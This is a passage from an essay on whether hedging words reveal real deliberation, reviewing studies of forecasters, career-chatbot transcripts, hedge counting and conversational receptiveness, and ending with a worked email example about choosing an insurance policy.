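Webb, Whitlow and Venter (2017), in *From Exploratory Talk to Abstract Reasoning*, report that studies of exploratory talk have found significant gains on the group version of the test. Even if these gains are real, they may not come from giving reasons alone, because the lessons also taught children to listen, share information and consult everyone. Nobody in the 1999 study learned only to say "because" more often, and that seems unlikely to have helped much.

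### Do better forecasters hedge more?

Forecasting tournaments make it possible to compare people's wording with how often they turn out to be right. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, studied 55,099 forecasts by 2,284 users of Good Judgment Open, a website where people estimate the probability of events such as a missile test and can explain their estimates in writing. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score:

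Brier score = average of (*f* − *o*)²

Here *f* is the probability a person gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 95% forecast for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.90, while a 60% forecast scores 0.36. The researchers adjusted the scores for the difficulty of the questions, then compared the 500 best forecasters with the 500 worst.

The best forecasters wrote a larger share of uncertain sentences and used more tentative words. Both differences were highly statistically significant, but in a comparison of a thousand people this doesn't mean they were large. The best forecasters also wrote longer explanations (69 words on average, against 47) and quoted outside sources more often. Phrases that helped a statistical model identify the best forecasters included "it seems unlikely" and two that introduce evidence, "based on the" and "according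 to".

Zong and colleagues then looked at differences within the same person, using notes in which 19 financial analysts predicted company earnings. They compared each forecast's error with the analyst's usual error. The 4,000 most accurate forecasts contained a *smaller* share of uncertain statements than the 4,000 least accurate.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. A careful forecaster hedges half of her forecasts and gets 70% of those and 90% of the rest right, or 80% overall. A careless one hedges a tenth of his and gets 45% of those and 65% of the rest right, or 63% overall. The forecaster who hedges more is right more often, yet both are less reliable when they hedge. In this example, hearing "might" from a stranger should make Tom slightly more confident that the stranger is careful, while hearing it from someone he knows well should mostly make him trust that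 particular statement less.

Zong and colleagues found that analysts who hedged more tended to be more accurate overall (the correlation between hedging and error was −.24), but with only 19 analysts, this could easily be due to chance.

*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) compares tentative words with two measures that come closer to exploratory language. One estimates how much a writer weighs opposing views, which tends to produce more "howevers". The other estimates whether the writer compares the case with similar past cases. The researchers took the first explanation each person gave for a question and calculated how strongly each measure correlated with accuracy in two sets of tournaments.

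| What the software measured | 2019 tournament (485 people) | 2010–2015 tournaments (1,948 yearly records) |
|---|---|---|
| Tentative words | .17 | .03 |
| Weighing opposing views | .20 | .28 |
| Comparing with past cases | .18 | .32 |

The .03 could be due to chance. Two forecasters were asked whether North Korea would launch a missile that summer. One speculated about what Kim Jong Un does when he feels ignored, and the other gave the year of the last such launch. The second explanation is more useful because it gives a reader some idea of how often launches happen. It contains no tentative words, so a count of hedges would miss it.

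Even a correlation of .32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. People who care about a question may write more, read more and forecast better, even if the writing itself doesn't improve the forecast. Longer explanations scored higher on both of the better measures, but those measures predicted accuracy more strongly than length did.

In an experiment during the earlier tournaments, the organisers randomly assigned people to receive training in probability or not, and to work alone or in a team. Training and teamwork were both associated with greater accuracy, more weighing of opposing views and more use of past cases. People in teams used slightly more tentative words than those working alone, but trained forecasters used fewer than untrained ones, so forecasters can become more accurate while sounding less tentative.

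The groups in this comparison may be less alike than random assignment would normally make them, because Karvetski and colleagues analysed only people who had explained at least ten forecasts. In the first year, only 14 of the roughly 200 untrained people working alone had done so, and those 14 were probably unusually keen.

In the last of these tournaments, forecasters could tick a box to report that they had considered similar past cases. Ticking the box correlated with accuracy at .15, while the software's measure of such comparisons in their written explanations correlated at .33. Tom would do better to look for a comparison in Maya's explanation than to ask her whether she had made one.

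### Hesitation and order in a career chatbot's transcripts

A forecaster's explanation is a single piece of writing, but people's wording can change from minute to minute in a conversation. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) tracked these changes in transcripts from a chatbot that helped young adults think about their careers.

In the underlying randomised trial, participants spent four days choosing a career goal, an obstacle to tackle and steps to take. Some discussed these with the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and others answered nearly the same questions in a written form. Chatbot users ended slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful. Their writing also contained more tentative language and, oddly, more language expressing certainty than the writing of people who used the form. The two differences were the same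 size (β = .19, in standard deviations).

Nepal and colleagues coded all 17,930 messages in the transcripts. Two people coded a sample, and the researchers used language models, checked against the human coders, to code the rest. Whenever a participant took a position, the coders rated how certain the wording was, from 1 to 5. "Maybe something with art, I really don't know" is a 1, "I guess accounting, if the classes go okay" is a 3, and a flat statement that the participant is applying to a nursing program in January is a 5.

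In the larger of the trial's two studies, certainty dipped in the middle of a session and rose towards the end, averaging 4.11 in first messages and 4.32 in last messages. A total for the whole conversation doesn't show this order. If Maya goes from "maybe the cheap one" to "definitely the cheap one", she uses one tentative word and one sure one, the same as if she had gone from "definitely" to "maybe", although in the first conversation she settled and in the second she began to doubt.

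Nepal and colleagues suggest, without claiming proof, that people wavered and then settled, which would put both kinds of word into the same transcript. The written form had no back-and-forth to rate, so nobody knows whether people who used it did the same. The rise in certainty was also small, at a fifth of a point. Certainty increased in only 36% of sessions and decreased in 24%. The chatbot's script asked people to choose something in every session, so some rise would be likely even if they had thought very little.

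Participants revised an earlier position in only 115 of their 6,491 messages (1.8%), mostly on the first day. Hedging without revision is weak evidence of a changed mind because people hedge for many other reasons. A participant who says "probably nursing" on Monday and again on Thursday may have been 70% sure all week. To show that someone changed their mind, an observer needs to know what they thought before and what they think now.

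People who leave a plan unchanged may still have examined it and found that it was right. One participant wrote that the conversations had made them question why they wanted to commit to their goals, and then realise that they really did want to.

People sometimes hedged when they were giving in. In one exchange, the chatbot asked a participant to choose between seeking advice and applying widely for jobs, and the participant wanted to do both. The chatbot praised the idea but asked again which to try first, and the participant guessed seeking advice, "maybe next week". A count of tentative words would score this answer as exploratory, though the participant had been more exploratory when proposing to do both.

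Participants answered 1,145 requests for a decision, and about 15% of the answers were not decisions. The chatbot almost always asked again. Just over half of these exchanges then ended in a commitment, with an average certainty of 3.82, about half a point lower than for other commitments. Participants who received more requests for a decision also had more doubts about their career plans at the end (β = .25), even after the researchers controlled for their initial doubts. The requests may not have caused the doubt, because undecided people attract repeated requests. Still, "I guess" in these transcripts sometimes meant the person had stopped resisting.

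### What word counts miss

People may hedge out of politeness or deference, or because they know nothing about a subject, in which case they may not have started deliberating. Others have learned that humility makes a good impression, so they add "I could be wrong" to opinions they don't intend to reconsider.

Counting hedges also misses uncertainty expressed in other ways. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) asked trained readers to rate how certain the wording of about 1,500 scientific findings sounded, and compared the ratings with the number of hedges. The correlation was .55, so the number of hedges accounted for about 30% of the variation in the ratings. One sentence expressed strong uncertainty by calling for further research into whether a relationship was causal, but it contained none of the hedges on the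 researchers' list.

Another kind of word count may reflect a person's habits more than their thinking about a particular question. Earlier researchers had found that students whose admissions essays used more articles and prepositions, and fewer pronouns and other storytelling words, later got better grades. They took this style as a sign of intellectual ability. Markowitz (2023) tested that assumption in *Analytic thinking as revealed by function words*, using two writing samples from each of 500 people. The style was linked most reliably to need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking. Someone who enjoys thinking might write this way even about a decision they made quickly. This word count doesn't measure hedging, but researchers who count hedges also face the question of whether their counts reflect habit or deliberation.

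Recordings of people solving puzzles offer some support for the fifth premise. In *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game*, Tomlin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recorded 18 pairs of strangers playing the cooperative video game *Portal 2*. When a pair completed one of the five hardest tasks, offers and suggestions of options fell by 38% and instructions to the partner fell by 56%, while celebrations and remarks unrelated to the game became more common. On the five easiest tasks, offers and instructions fell by less than 30%. People apparently talk about options more while they still have something to work out.

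The recordings only show what happens when people stop because they have succeeded. The same drop might follow when people stop because they are sick of the puzzle. A language model labelled most of the remarks, and it agreed only weakly with human coders about what each remark was for (κ = .28, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Human coders did little better at judging how uncertain a speaker was. Their agreement was .39, whether they only read the transcripts or could also hear and watch the players. If trained coders disagree this much, Tom should not be too confident about what Maya's "might" means.

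### Engaging without giving in

Listeners may also mistake a willingness to engage for a willingness to agree. Psychologists use the term "conversational receptiveness" for wording that shows a willingness to engage thoughtfully with an opposing view. Speakers can show it by acknowledging the other person's perspective, pointing out where they agree, and hedging their own claims. Tom is being receptive while still disagreeing about which policy to choose if he says, "I can see why the low premium appeals to you, but that policy probably leaves out your medicine, so I still prefer the other one."

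Isley, Gaebler and colleagues studied this difference (*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, 2026) because researchers who test language models for flattery often count validation and indirectness as signs of it. They took comments from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. In each case, the most popular comment said the person had behaved badly. The team then had a language model rewrite the comments to sound more receptive without changing the verdict.

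The rewritten comments scored 1.5 standard deviations higher on receptiveness, and 97.9% of them kept the same verdict. Even so, they scored higher on common tests for flattery. In an experiment with 200 people, readers rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, and thought the person asking for advice would be more likely to listen to them.

The experiment supports the distinction between engaging and giving in, but it also weakens the fifth premise. The language model added hedges and acknowledgements to verdicts that people had already reached. If editing can make a finished judgment sound open, a receptive tone doesn't prove that anyone reconsidered it. A receptive tone may be valuable for other reasons, such as keeping a conversation going long enough for someone to mention a new fact.

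People can also give in without engaging with the argument. If Tom says "fine, you're right, let's take the cheap one" at eleven at night, he has changed his stated position, as the mock jurors with no legal analysis did in the noisy room. A change of position is better evidence of thought when the speaker gives a relevant reason for it, such as a clause in the policy, rather than the other person's persistence.

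### Stronger signs in a short passage

The most useful signs of deliberation are a named alternative, a stated test and an actual revision with a reason. Suppose Tom sends his brother this email:

> I could be wrong, and there may be all sorts of things to consider. On Monday I preferred the cheap policy because it saves us $900 a year. But Maya's medicine costs $3,600 a year, so if only the expensive policy covers it, we'd lose money on the cheap one. I decided to check both lists of covered drugs before signing. The medicine is only on the expensive policy's list, so we should definitely take that one.

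The opening sentence is the most tentative and the least informative. It mentions no alternative and gives Tom's brother nothing to check. The second sentence records what Tom thought on Monday and why, so his brother can recognise a later change of mind.

In the third sentence, Tom names a situation in which the expensive policy would be better and gives a figure that shows why it matters. The fourth describes a test that could have come out either way. In the last sentence, he reports the result and revises his choice because of it. That sentence includes the word "definitely", so a program that scored each sentence by its tentative and confident words would rate the opening as the most open-minded part of the email and the revision as the most closed.

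His brother still has to trust that Tom looked at the lists. If the email had stopped after the fourth sentence, it would have shown only that Tom had a sensible plan, and people often abandon such plans when the document is forty pages long. A revision isn't essential, though. If both lists had included the medicine, Tom would have kept the cheap policy, and his thinking would have been just as good.
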